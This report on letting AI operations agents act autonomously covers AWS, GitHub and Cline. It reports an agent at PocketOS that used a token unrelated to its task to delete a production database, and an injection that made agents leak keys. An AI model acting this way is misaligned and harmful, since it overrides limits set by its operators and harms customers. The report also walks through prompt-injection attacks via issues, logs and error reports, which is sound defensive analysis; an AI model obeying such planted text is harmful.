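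Whether Mitchell and colleagues' argument covers an agent with a terminal depends on what counts as a constraint in their definition of full autonomy. An agent that writes and runs shell scripts is at the top of their scale, because a shell script is code. Under the definition, however, an agent confined to a few directories is not fully autonomous, while one with a root shell and no approval gate probably is. Adding a gate would make the second agent semi-autonomous, which Mitchell and colleagues support. They and the agencies would give similar advice about the database server today. They would disagree later, because the agencies would let autonomy grow with the evidence, while Mitchell and colleagues insist that humans always keep some control.

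### Where "low-risk" ends

Supporters of autonomous mode can object that the agencies already accept much of their case. The May guidance recommends "graduated autonomy", in which operators give an agent more independence in stages, evaluate it continuously and withdraw that independence after failures. For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest approval by several agents, adding a human only when the stakes are high. These recommendations are hard to reconcile with using agents *only* for low-risk tasks, unless "low-risk" describes where an organisation should start. The agencies' conclusion supports this reading, since it ties their caution to the present immaturity of security practices, evaluation methods and standards.

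The NCSC's later advice makes the stages more concrete. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the agency distinguishes between deployments where humans approve actions beforehand, those where humans monitor and can intervene, and those without human review. The choice should depend on the consequences of unexpected behaviour. Organisations may want to run agents only during office hours at first, then extend this to nights and weekends once their controls have proved effective. An agent that repairs a disk at 3 a.m. would therefore come late in the process, although autonomy saves the most time at night. The NCSC published this advice on 20 August and plans to replace it with formal guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

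Microsoft suggests watching an agent's proposals for two to four weeks, which is a form of graduated autonomy. Its default setting for incident response plans, Autonomous, fits the agencies' advice less well, because the agencies want an agent to stop and escalate uncertain cases to a human by default.

The dispute is therefore partly about which commands count as low-risk. On the database server, both sides would let the agent measure directories and write a report. The agencies clearly oppose unreviewed deletions like the one in which Mukkolakkal's agent removed 347 gigabytes. Compressing data and enlarging the disk fall in between, and the guidance does not give a single answer for either.

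*Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* calls for human approval of "high impact or state-changing actions", which include compressing a file because it changes the state of the server. But compression can also be one of the narrow, reversible, pre-approved actions that the same document lets agents take. The two recommendations are consistent only if approving a class of commands months ahead counts as approval. Enlarging the disk is not reversible, but under the May guidance it might not need approval at all, because an error would usually do little harm.

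| Question | What the agencies recommend | What operators have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the approval rules? | Designers or operators, never the agent | Who in the organisation may change them |
| Which actions wait for a human? | System resets, network egress, and deletions of critical records or logs | Less clear cases, such as enlarging a disk |
| How much access should an agent have? | The minimum for its task | Whether the task needs a shell |
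| When may autonomy grow? | After continuous evaluation | How much evidence is enough |
| Who answers for errors? | People named in advance | How to divide responsibility between the approver and whoever granted access |

For operational technology, the agencies refer readers to separate principles from December 2025.

They also leave open what should happen when nobody answers the request for approval. Their general rule is that an agent in doubt should stop and escalate, but the disk keeps filling while it waits. The PostgreSQL server would probably crash after 50 minutes without corrupting data, which many companies would prefer to a mistaken deletion. If the server also supplies readings for a waterworks' chlorine dose, waiting may be dangerous too. The operator has to decide before the alert whether the agent may do anything without a reply, and whom it should wake next.

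## The case for letting the agent diagnose while fixed code acts

An operator can decide in advance which changes to permit by writing them as ordinary code. An alert still starts the agent, which reads the logs and works out what has gone wrong, but the agent has no shell on the live server. It picks an action from a short list and fills in a few values. Engineers have already written and tested the program that checks those values and makes the change.

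If the agent only diagnoses and fixed code acts, the system can make only the changes that a scripted runbook could. The operator can still expect the time savings that AWS's customers reported, because those came from faster investigation. The separation also limits what an attacker can do by hiding instructions in an alert.

### AWS's mitigation plans

Help Net Security's *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents* (2026) describes how AWS's DevOps Agent responds when a new firewall rule blocks a company's own traffic. An alarm in AWS's monitoring service triggers a short program, which signs the alarm with a secret key and posts it to the agent's web address. The agent reads the firewall's logs and rules, the network routes and the record of recent account changes, then presents a mitigation plan for review.

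According to AWS, a plan includes steps to resolve the incident, check that the fix worked and undo it if necessary. The plan may recommend adding capacity if a database is rejecting writes because it has reached its write capacity, or going back to the previous version if a software release caused the fault.

A person can carry out the plan or pass it to another tool. In one example from AWS, the company's coding agent Kiro runs unattended in a release pipeline, edits the code, validates safety constraints and opens a pull request to propose the changes. Kiro is not fixed code, since it chooses its own edits. The safeguard is the pull request, which does not alter the project's code until somebody accepts it.

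DevOps Agent can itself change more than it could at the start of 2026. In June, AWS still said that the agent's own tools could not alter resources, except to open tickets and support cases, even if a customer gave it broader permissions. AWS's *What's new* lists two later changes. In July, AWS limited the agent's sandbox, an isolated environment where it can write and run code, to read-only operations on the customer's AWS resources, so the agent has a terminal that cannot change the live system. On 25 August, AWS added "directed actions", operations that an operator explicitly asks the agent to perform. Those that create or modify resources are off by default.

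Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, quotes AWS's guide to directed actions and tests them. A change can go ahead only if it lies in

R ∩ S ∩ A, but not in D.

R is the set of actions that the customer's role for the agent permits, S is the set that AWS supports, A is the set that an operator has approved for this occasion, and D is the set that the agent won't perform even with approval, such as deleting a resource. After approval, AWS issues temporary credentials that work only for the approved operation and resources.

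R can be very large. AWS's ready-made permissions policy, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*, excludes most operations in nine identity and account services but permits everything else on every resource. The protection therefore comes from the other three sets, and one of those, A, depends on a human reading the request.

AWS's *Document history* records that in December AWS documented how to run a mitigation plan one stage at a time in chat, stop it, and roll back changes. By then the product had been renamed AWS Ops Agent, which MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* describes as the next evolution of DevOps Agent. If directed actions are switched off, the agent diagnoses and something else acts. The product is closer to what the security agencies recommend when directed actions are on, because every change waits for a person.

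Customers can also weaken the read-only design by connecting their own tools. AWS warns that such tools may lack the controls of its native ones and tells customers to make sure their tools are read-only.

### GitHub's safe outputs

GitHub, which hosts software projects, separates the agent from the change more strictly. Its Agentic Workflows can start an agent when something happens in a project, such as a user reporting a bug. In GitHub's ordinary automation, every step shares broad access. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that this suits fixed scripts but could let one wrong action by an agent do a lot of damage. GitHub therefore assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't and will misuse the channels it is allowed to use.

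A workflow that files bug reports runs as follows:

1. The event starts a job in which the agent has read-only permission.
2. The agent calls a tool named create_issue. The tool creates nothing, and only records the request and its values in a file. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* calls this component the gateway.
3. The agent finishes. Other software removes secrets from its output and scans the output for threats.
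4. A separate job, which has permission to write issues, validates the request and creates the issue.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs* lists limits on each type of operation as a benefit. If the agent may add changes to an existing pull request, the person who set up the workflow can require that pull request to have a particular title prefix and label. By default, changes can go only to the pull request that triggered the run, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*. Pull requests that a workflow creates also don't start the project's automated tests by default, which makes it harder for one run's output to set off further events.

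The drawback of this design is that the agent never sees whether its changes worked, because all writes happen after it has stopped. An engineer who restarts a service and finds it still broken tries something else, but the agent would need a new event to start it again.

GitHub's design is also safer on GitHub than it would be on a database server. Most of the permitted outputs are comments, labels, bug reports and proposed code, which someone reads before they affect a running system. GitHub says operators can write custom jobs that act on the agent's output, but one that restarts a database takes effect immediately.

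### Three actions for a full disk

For the database server whose disk is 95% full at 3 a.m., an operator might write a catalogue of three actions.

| Action | What the agent chooses | What the fixed code checks |
|---|---|---|
| Compress old logs | A directory | The directory is on a list that leaves out the write-ahead log; the files are more than a week old; no program has them open; there is room for the compressed copies |
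| Enlarge the disk | The disk and its new size, along with the current size | The disk belongs to the server that raised the alert; the current size is still correct; the increase is at most 30%; nobody has enlarged the disk in the past 24 hours |
| Delete the reserve file | Nothing | The file is at its fixed location, has the expected size and is not a link to something else |

Engineers created the reserve file in advance to take up space, as they did with the emergency file in GitLab's runbook. Deletion is probably the safest response to the full disk here because the agent can only answer yes or no, whereas it was the riskiest when an agent could choose what to delete.

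At a gigabyte a minute, the one-terabyte disk will be full at 3:50. Deleting a 10-gigabyte reserve file would postpone that to 4:00. Compressing 40 gigabytes of logs to a tenth of their size would instead postpone it to 4:26, and enlarging the disk by 300 gigabytes would postpone it to 8:50, when an engineer should be at work. A sensible operator would base the 30% limit on that calculation.

The fixed code must treat the agent's values only as data. If it pastes a directory name into a shell command, and that name contains a semicolon followed by a second command, the shell could run the second command too. The agent would then have unrestricted shell access again, with the fixed code's permissions.

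Sometimes no action in the catalogue fixes the problem. The agent might find that the write-ahead log is growing because a second database server has stopped collecting it, so the first server keeps every file the second may still need. The second server needs to be fixed or disconnected, and the catalogue includes neither action. The agent could enlarge the disk to gain five hours, but it should also wake an engineer and report its findings. If somebody has already enlarged the disk that day, the code rejects the request and the agent can only wake the engineer.

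The agent's choices therefore have to include "none of these", or the model may pick the closest match. The fixed code should also call the engineer if no valid request arrives within, say, ten minutes, because a crashed agent can't send one.

With a catalogue, the operator can estimate L, the loss from a harmful action, separately for each entry, which makes it easier to decide when acting at once is worthwhile. If an action adds at most 300 gigabytes to a machine that can stay on throughout, L is little more than a larger bill. The operator could let the fixed code take that action immediately and require approval for the others.

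### The incidents that still wait

Takayama's test shows how quickly an agent can run into the limits of a list. Takayama deliberately deleted a firewall rule that let traffic reach a database. The agent investigated and planned to restore the rule, but that action wasn't on AWS's list, so it couldn't run even though the role permitted it. In another scenario, the problem was a network route. The agent asked for approval and added the route, and the application recovered. Two demonstrations can't show how many real incidents the list covers, but restoring a deleted firewall rule is an ordinary repair.

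The agent also won't perform operations that pass a role, which means giving a new machine or program the access rights of an existing role. AWS forbids this because it could indirectly extend what the agent can do. But this means the agent can't replace a failed server with a new one that needs such a role. It also couldn't have deleted the stale Cassandra files that Mukkolakkal's agent removed, so that cluster would have stayed down until an engineer arrived.

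Supporters of autonomous mode can fairly say that companies want agents for exactly these incidents. One reply is that whenever an engineer solves a new problem, the team can add the solution to the list of actions. But somebody has to test and maintain every action, and tired engineers will be tempted to add a general one such as "run this script", which would give the agent the equivalent of an open shell.

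### A valid request can still be wrong

An agent's request can pass the checks even if the agent's diagnosis is wrong. For example, one mitigation AWS describes is raising the limit on how many requests a service accepts. This restores the service if the extra requests come from real customers. If they come from an attacker or a faulty program that keeps retrying, the higher limit lets them through to the database behind the service. Checking the agent's request may not prevent this, because it could contain the same values in either case.

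Small actions can also cause harm when repeated. An agent that enlarges the same disk every few days may hide the fact that a program is writing far too many logs. A false alert across 1,000 servers could produce 1,000 requests, each of which passes every check. GitHub similarly warns that a rogue agent in its workflows could overwhelm a project's maintainers with pointless issues and pull requests. A catalogue therefore needs limits on the total number of actions as well as on each one. Conventional tools already offer such limits. AWS Systems Manager, for example, can run a coded runbook on many machines with rate controls.

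Even "read-only" needs a careful definition. AWS says that since August, customers have been able to let DevOps Agent decrypt data with their keys. Decryption changes nothing on the server, but it exposes information to the agent that would otherwise be protected.

### When AWS's own automation failed

Late on 19 October 2025, fixed code caused one of the largest cloud outages of the year. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the sequence of events. DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs look up its address in DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses. One component, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan for which machines each DynamoDB address should lead to. Three independent copies of another component, the Enactor, apply the plans.

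Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that it is newer than the one in use. That night, one Enactor passed the check and was then unusually delayed. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them and started a clean-up to delete old plans. At the same moment, the delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address in Northern Virginia and overwrote the new plan with its old one. The clean-up then deleted that old plan while it was in use, which removed every network address for the service. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

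Engineers identified the DNS fault after 50 minutes and restored the records by 2:25 a.m. But AWS says the whole event ended at 2:20 p.m., about 14 and a half hours after it began, because other automatic systems failed in turn. The software that manages the physical machines behind AWS's rented servers tried to reconnect to all of them, but there were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. Later, health checks wrongly marked some working load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, as faulty. An automatic failover then took healthy capacity out of service until engineers switched it off at 9:36 a.m.

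In this account, an outdated check and a clean-up process with permission to delete were enough to cause the outage, and no language model was involved. AWS disabled the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the defect, and said it would limit how much capacity one load balancer can lose in a failover.

The outage doesn't show that fixed code fails more often than agents do. AWS calls automation crucial for keeping hundreds of thousands of DNS records up to date, but doesn't say how many updates succeed. Fixed code is also easier to correct after a failure, since engineers could reconstruct the exact order of events and change the faulty step. With an agent, they may not be able to reproduce the decision that caused the damage.

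The full-disk catalogue could fail in much the same way. Suppose two alerts start two agents, and each asks to enlarge the disk by 30%. If the code adds 30% twice, the disk grows from 1,000 to 1,690 gigabytes. To prevent this, the agent has to state the disk's current size in its request. After the first enlargement, the size in the second request is out of date, and the code can reject it. The code must check the size at the moment it makes the change, and allow only one change at a time. Human approval makes the problem worse, because a plan approved at 8 a.m. may be based on readings from 3 a.m.

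A catalogue probably wouldn't have helped AWS's engineers much that night. An agent might have found the DNS fault in less than 50 minutes, but the existing automation could not repair it, and AWS had no established recovery procedure for the overloaded machine manager. A catalogue is likely to be least useful in the largest failures, which are often unforeseen.

Some of AWS's customers would have had trouble even getting a diagnosis. Alerts reach DevOps Agent through Lambda, AWS's service for running short programs, and Lambda was returning errors in Northern Virginia within minutes of the failure. Some administrators could not sign in to approve anything until 1:25 a.m., and nobody could open a support case there until 2:40. Operators who depend on fixed code to repair a critical system should therefore run that code, and the alarm that alerts engineers, somewhere that won't fail with it.

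## Attackers' instructions inside alerts, tickets and logs

If the alarm service fails along with everything else, no agent starts. A false alarm can do more harm than a missed one, because the person who caused it may also have written some of the text the agent reads next.

Suppose the database server also stores the logs of a public website. Whenever a visitor requests a page that doesn't exist, the web server logs the address they typed. Anyone on the internet can therefore add text to that log without breaking into anything. When the disk fills up and an alert starts an agent, the agent will probably look for the largest files, open the log and read that text.

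In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker leaves instructions where the model will read them later, such as on a web page or in a support ticket, rather than typing them to the model directly. Both direct and indirect injections can work because a model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data.

Event triggers make these attacks easier. An attacker who hides instructions on a web page has to wait until somebody asks an assistant to read it, and that person may notice if the assistant does something odd. An attacker who can cause an event can choose when the agent runs, perhaps the night before a public holiday, when nobody is watching. The agent already holds the credentials it needs for repairs, so the attacker doesn't need any, as with any confused deputy.

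How much control the attacker has depends on the trigger. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that start on an alert, a ticket or a schedule. Attackers can set off many alerts by sending enough failed requests. A ticket gives them the most control, because they write it themselves. If the agent runs on a schedule, they can't choose the time, but they can leave their text in the logs and wait.

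### Bug reports that reach a shell

The clearest cases come from GitHub, where strangers can report bugs in a public project by opening issues or propose code changes in pull requests. Many projects use agents to sort these automatically. Security companies have found that some of those agents could run shell commands while holding the project's passwords and access tokens.

*PromptPwnd*, by Rein Daelman of the security company Aikido, describes one such flaw in Google's project for its coding agent Gemini CLI. When someone opened an issue, an automated workflow copied the title and body into the model's prompt. Google had allowed the agent only four shell commands, which printed text and viewed, edited or commented on issues. Using only these commands, the model in Aikido's test followed instructions hidden in an issue and wrote its access tokens into the issue's text, where any visitor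 to a public project could have read them. Aikido used a private copy of the project and test credentials, and Google fixed the flaw within four days of the report. Daelman says at least five Fortune 500 companies are also affected. Aikido sells a scanner for this kind of flaw, so it benefits from a high count, but Google's fix confirms that at least one important project had the flaw.

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published *Comment and Control*, which showed the same weakness in three widely used agents. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, he worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University and tested Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and the GitHub Copilot Agent. According to *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*,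 Guan put an instruction in the title of a pull request in one test, and Anthropic's agent posted its own API key as a comment. The attacker didn't need a server to receive the key, because both the instruction and the key passed through GitHub.

Anthropic's agent checks proposed code for security problems, so it has to read what outsiders submit. All three companies paid Guan a bounty, but none issued a public advisory or a CVE, the standard identifier administrators use to track known flaws (Lyons, 2026, *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*). Guan told Lyons he was certain some users were still on a vulnerable version.

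Researchers from the security company Novee presented more flaws at the Black Hat conference in August. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that they needed only one untrusted GitHub issue to compromise agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. SC Media reports that hidden instructions could make Claude Code execute code on the machine running the workflow, and that a later flaw let an attacker extract data by encoding it in requests to a Hugging Face repository. The flaw in Gemini CLI received a severity score of 10, the highest possible. Novee found the problems in the vendors' own projects with default settings, so it's hard to blame them only on careless customers.

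### From an issue title to a compromised release

In one case, somebody published an unauthorised version of a real product, probably after an attack of this kind. Cline is an open-source coding agent that, according to its developers, has passed five million installs. In December 2025 they added an agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, to respond to new issues. The security researcher Adnan Khan, who blogs as adnanthekhan, explains in *Clinejection* (2026) how an attacker could get from an issue to the product:

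1. The attacker opens an issue, and the workflow inserts its title directly into the agent's prompt.
2. The agent follows instructions in the title and installs a software package that the attacker controls. The package runs a script during installation, before the model has any chance to inspect it.
3. The script fills the project's cache, a store of files that its automated jobs share, with over 10 gigabytes of junk. GitHub discards the older files to make room, and the script puts altered copies in their place.
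4. At about 2 a.m. UTC, the job that publishes Cline's nightly test version loads the altered files, and the attacker's code inside them steals the publishing credentials.

Cline had limited the agent's GitHub permissions, and the only secret the agent could access directly was a key for Anthropic's service. The agent could not publish anything itself, but it could write to a cache that a job with more permissions relied on. The credentials for publishing the nightly version also worked for publishing the version that most people use.

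Khan reproduced the first part of the attack in a copy of the project, and Claude ran the command in every attempt. He reported the flaw on 1 January and wrote to Cline several more times without getting a substantive answer, so he published it on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow that day and replaced its credentials, but deleted the wrong token. On 17 February, someone used the token that was still active to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw on the user's computer. Cline withdrew that version after about eight hours.

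Sources disagree about how certain the link to the issue title is. Snyk's *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states that the attacker exploited the flaw Khan had found. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a security newsletter, adds that the attacker came across Khan's demonstration before he published his findings. Khan only presumes that the attacker used the flaw, and SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker got the token. Khan did see suspicious failures in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February, of a kind that his own cache-poisoning tool leaves behind. The cache is therefore the likely route, though the attacker could have reached the cache in some other way.

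### Logs that strangers can write

An operations agent mostly reads telemetry, meaning logs, measurements and records of how requests moved through a system. Outsiders can't edit telemetry, but they can influence what programs record. Error messages give them the best opportunity to do this, because a useful one includes the input that caused the error.

Pasquini and colleagues built a tool that automates the attack. It maps a website's exposed pages and forms, then sends malformed requests with the attacker's text in every field it can safely change. In one test, 120 requests to a test social network left the text in 29 telemetry records. The attacker doesn't need an account on the server or need to know which agent or model the company uses.

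The injected text describes a plausible but false cause for the errors, followed by a fix that would weaken the system. Pasquini and colleagues call this adversarial reward-hacking, because it offers the agent an easy way to complete its task. The agent keeps investigating the incident as its operator asked, but relies on false evidence, whereas an ordinary injection is meant to change the task.

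The researchers tested this on three applications: the social network, an online shop and a hotel booking site. They used two agent designs, two OpenAI models and three harmful fixes, and ran each of the 36 combinations five times. None of the applications had a fault. An alert started the agent when more than 100 requests failed in a minute, and the attacker's own requests could trigger it. The attack succeeded in 90% of the 180 trials.

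| What varied | Success rate of the attack |
|---|---|
| Application | Social network 97%, online shop 92%, hotel booking 82% |
| Agent design | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Harmful fix | Downgrade to a vulnerable version 93%, add the attacker's software source 88%, weaken the configuration 88% |

The hotel site was the hardest to attack because an outsider could insert text only into recorded web addresses, which garbled it. More than four in five attempts on the site still worked.

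An attack counted as successful if the agent proposed or executed the harmful fix, so the figures don't measure how often a company with an approval gate would have been harmed. Another model judged whether the fix matched the attacker's, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 runs they checked by hand. The agents often added true details the attacker hadn't supplied, such as the exact version of the web server, which would make the false diagnosis more convincing to an engineer.

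The 90% is a poor estimate for a current model behind current safeguards, because GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are old models and the main trials had no defence against the attack. But a test by the security company Tenet, which ended in June 2026, suggests that newer agents still have the problem. Tenet studied Sentry, a service that collects error reports from other companies' software. According to Forkast, Sentry accepts a report from anyone who has a project's identifier, and attackers can find these identifiers in the code of public websites. Tenet found 2,388 organisations with exposed identifiers. It submitted false error reports that included a supposed solution, and coding agents at more than 100 companies ran its test program, according to Hackread's *Agentjacking* (2026). The technique worked on Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI Codex.

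That count leaves out every agent that read a false report and ignored it, so it isn't a success rate. These were also coding agents, and developers may have started many of them by hand. But an agent that starts whenever Sentry receives a new error would read the same reports with nobody present.

### Restricting who can start the agent

The simplest defence is to let only trusted people trigger the agent. By default, Claude Code's and Codex's GitHub integrations run only if the person who caused the event has permission to change the project. Cline had turned this check off so that its agent would respond to everyone. Daelman calls that setting extremely dangerous, and says that in Aikido's tests an attacker who could trigger such a workflow could almost always get it to leak a privileged token. This was true even if the prompt left out the attacker's text and Claude looked it up itself.

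With the check on, a stranger's issue would not have started Cline's agent. But Cline added the agent to handle issues from the public, and the check would have excluded most of the public because they can't change the project.

The check covers only the sender, as does the gateway that accepts an alert containing a stranger's log line. A project's maintainer can pass the check and ask an agent to review an outsider's pull request, which may contain an attacker's instructions. Outsiders can't start an agent that runs on a schedule, but Pasquini and colleagues got similar results when they tested their attack on scheduled agents.

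### Removing strangers' words

An operator could instead remove outsiders' text before the agent sees it. Pasquini and colleagues propose a program, AIOpsShield, that does this for telemetry. Before the agent goes into service, the operator runs the attack tool against the company's own application, with a harmless marker word in place of the attack. An outsider could write to any telemetry field where the marker appears. A model then drafts a template for each kind of record, and from then on AIOpsShield replaces the contents of those fields with labels such as "User#12".

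The agent can't read what a user typed, but the same input always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused 500 errors. The three applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates. With AIOpsShield in place, none of the attacks succeeded, and the agents did about as well as before on ordinary incidents. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes telemetry as a channel that an adversary can write to, and cites the result as evidence that such attacks can be prevented.

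This is the most encouraging result against telemetry attacks, but the researchers repeated their earlier attacks, so the experiment doesn't show how well AIOpsShield would work against someone who had studied it and was looking for a field without a template. They think defenders have the advantage because they can read the application's source code and attackers usually can't. They also recommend that engineers check the templates by hand. An operator would have to repeat the process after software updates, since one new error message can add a field without a template.

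Sometimes an outsider's text is also the best clue. If a program crashes whenever a username contains an apostrophe, an agent that sees only "User#12" may never find out why, although an engineer can still read the original log. Removing outsiders' text is a bigger problem for tickets, because a customer's description of a fault is almost entirely free text and little would be left.

Removing words also doesn't prevent an attacker from creating misleading numbers. Someone who sends thousands of requests can still make a healthy website look overloaded, and an agent might respond by renting more machines or restarting a service that works.

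### Models that resist most attempts

Developers also train models to recognise injections, which clearly helps against familiar ones. Pasquini and colleagues collected ten standard injections from public sources and tried them on the combination that had been easiest to attack. None worked, and in 54% of runs the agent identified the text as malicious. But their tailored text succeeded in most trials. It also consistently got past three injection detectors: Microsoft's PromptShields, Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 and DataSentinel. A model's record against known attacks is therefore weak evidence of how it will do against tailored ones.

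One reason may be that a model can learn to disregard instructions in a log more easily than false information. Anthropic's label for untrusted data warns the model against following instructions, but a false statement about the cause of an error doesn't have to look like an instruction. An operations agent also can't disregard an alert's contents altogether, because it needs them to find out what went wrong.

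Better training could still make successful attacks rare. Whether that would be enough depends on how many times an attacker can try. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

| Success rate per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
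| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If each injection attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts. An agent that takes ten minutes over each alert would process 100 attempts in less than 17 hours, and making them would take the attacker almost no money or effort. Resisting 99% of injections would be impressive, but that alone wouldn't make a model safe to connect to a public trigger and a root shell.

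Attempts aren't really independent, however. A model that resists a text once will probably resist it again, so an attacker who only repeats the same text will succeed less often than the figures in the table. A capable attacker would vary the text, or practise in private on the same model and send only what works. Khan's copy of Cline's project shows how easy this practice can be when the workflow is public.

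Failed attempts can also reveal the attacker. Suppose each attempt has probability *s* of succeeding and probability *b* of failing and getting the attacker permanently blocked. Even with unlimited attempts, the chance that the attacker ever succeeds is then *s* / (*s* + *b*). If *s* is 1% and *b* is 50%, that is about 2%, compared with near certainty if nobody ever blocks them. Detection therefore helps a lot, but only if someone acts on the agent's warning and the attacker can't return from another address. Overnight, when staff may not see the warning, it would help to have fixed code that switches the trigger off after the first one.

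Attackers also change the earlier comparison between acting at once and waiting for approval. With a possible loss of $5 million and a wait that costs $20,000, acting at once made sense only if review would prevent harm in fewer than 0.4% of incidents. Suppose the agent follows 84% of tailored injections, as GPT-4.1 did, and a reviewer would catch every one. Review would then prevent harm in 0.4% of incidents if attackers caused just one alert in 210. If the agent followed only 1% of injections, attackers would have to cause 40% of alerts. Better resistance therefore makes a big difference, but attackers decide how many false alerts to send. Waiting may also cost nothing during a staged incident, since the system may be working normally, as the websites in Pasquini and colleagues' experiment were.

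### Readers that cannot act

The remaining defence is to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit what the agent reading untrusted text can do. This is the strongest argument for letting the agent diagnose while fixed code acts. Suppose an attacker completely controls the agent's diagnosis on the database server. With the three-action catalogue, the attacker can have old logs compressed, enlarge the disk by 30% once a day, or delete the reserve file. Deleting the reserve file isn't harmless, because it could make it easier to fill the disk later. But none of these actions installs the attacker's software or deletes a customer's record.

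The GitHub cases show that free-text output can undermine this separation when the agent also holds secrets. Google's agent had only four commands, but one of them published free text, which could include the secrets it held. An agent that reads text from strangers should therefore hold as few secrets as possible. It should also choose its answers from a list wherever possible, because it can't put an access token in an answer chosen from four options. GitHub's Agentic Workflows allow free text and rely on other software to remove secrets from it. Novee's second attack on Claude Code encoded the stolen data, which suggests that searching for recognisable secrets may not be enough.

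Some operations systems pass the diagnosis to a second agent, which carries out the repair through a shell. Pasquini and colleagues intend their attack to work on these systems too. If the second agent accepts free-text recommendations from the first, the attacker's false fix can reach it even though the first agent has no shell.

Cline's agent shows that the boundary must also cover files. An agent that can write to a cache, a script or a configuration file can act through the next program that reads it, possibly hours later and with greater permissions. Such an agent is not "read-only" just because it lacks permission to publish.

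An operator who still wants an agent to act immediately through an open shell should consider everything the agent may read during a run, including the alert that starts it. Even if a full-disk alert contains only numbers from the company's own monitoring program and no outsider can trigger it, the agent can still read text written by an outsider when it opens a log. Injection is a much weaker objection to autonomous mode on a machine that never stores text from outside. The operator of a public web server would need to remove that text reliably or keep the agent that reads it away from the shell.

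## Damaging commands with no attacker involved

An agent can misread an ordinary fault, or choose a repair that does more damage than the fault, even if it never reads text from strangers. An agent did this in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that provides software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database with a single request to Railway, the cloud provider that hosted it. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published his account a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He describes this chain of events:

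1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of the system that developers use for testing, when it found that a login credential didn't match.
2. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database's files.
3. It needed an access token to do this, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token worked for every operation on Railway, including deletion.
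4. The agent sent the deletion request, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held production data, and Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume. The newest other backup that Crane could find was three months old.

The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, a Saturday, the rental firms had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

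Railway confirmed part of this and corrected part of it in a post by its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

| What Crane claimed | What Railway said afterwards |
|---|---|
| One request deleted the production volume | Railway confirms this, and adds that nobody had told the agent to delete a database |
| There was no confirmation step and no undo | This was true of direct requests; in the dashboard, customers could undo the same deletion for 48 hours |
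| Every token has full access | Railway offered three narrower kinds of access, but its process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious |
| The backups went with the volume | The backups looked unavailable in the dashboard, and Railway also keeps copies at another site |
| Three months of data were gone | Railway recovered all the data |

Railway could see only the request that reached its servers, so the accounts of the credential mismatch and the task in staging rest on Crane's word. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The article describes the data as restored "apparently in full" and quotes Crane confirming the recovery on 27 April.

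PocketOS therefore lost about three days to the deletion rather than three months of records. But the recovery depended on copies that Crane didn't know about, and Railway took more than 30 hours to tell him whether it could restore anything.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, the model wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken. Crane treats this as a confession, but a model composes such an explanation after the event, and the explanation may be wrong. One of the rules it quoted also covered less than Crane suggests. The rule prohibited destructive commands in git, the tool developers use to track changes to code, but the agent had sent a web request. A filter that enforced the rule exactly as written would not have blocked the deletion.

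Crane's account mentions no alert, so the agent was working on a task that somebody had set. If an alert about failed logins in staging had started it, every step could have happened the same way. The main difference would be how soon anyone noticed. Crane had contacted Railway within ten minutes, but if an alert had started the agent at 3 a.m., the first person to notice might have been a customer waiting for a car. A token that could only manage domains would have prevented the deletion in either case.

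### Replit and Kiro

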